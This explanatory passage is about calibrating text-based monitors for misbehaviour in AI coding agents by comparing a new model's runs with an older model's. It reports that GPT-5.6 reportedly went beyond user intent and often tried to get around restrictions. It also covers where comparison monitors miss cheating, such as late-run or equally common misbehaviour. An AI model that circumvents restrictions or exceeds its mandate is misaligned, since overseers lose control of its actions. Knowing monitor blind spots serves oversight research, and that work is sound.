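Developers can also compare a new model's runs with those of an older model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tests. The company also says that its new long-running model often tried to get around restrictions where earlier models would stop. Runs from the earlier models should therefore contain less of this behaviour. A developer could set a threshold that flags 1% of the old model's runs and apply it to the new model's runs. If it flags 3% of the new runs, some of the extra flags may be for misbehaviour that a threshold set on the new model's own runs would have missed.

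But longer runs alone might explain the increase. If the steps are independent and the new model's runs are three times as long, the same threshold would flag 3% of them without any change in behaviour. The developer can compare runs of similar length on similar tasks, or compare only the first 200 steps of each run, though the second method would miss problems that develop later. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so misbehaviour may well be concentrated late in those runs.

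The comparison also requires a monitor that reads text, because a probe trained on one model's activations generally doesn't work on another's. The older runs contain misbehaviour too, so the comparison can only reveal misbehaviour that has become more common. If both models cheat equally often, the monitor will raise the same number of alarms for each.
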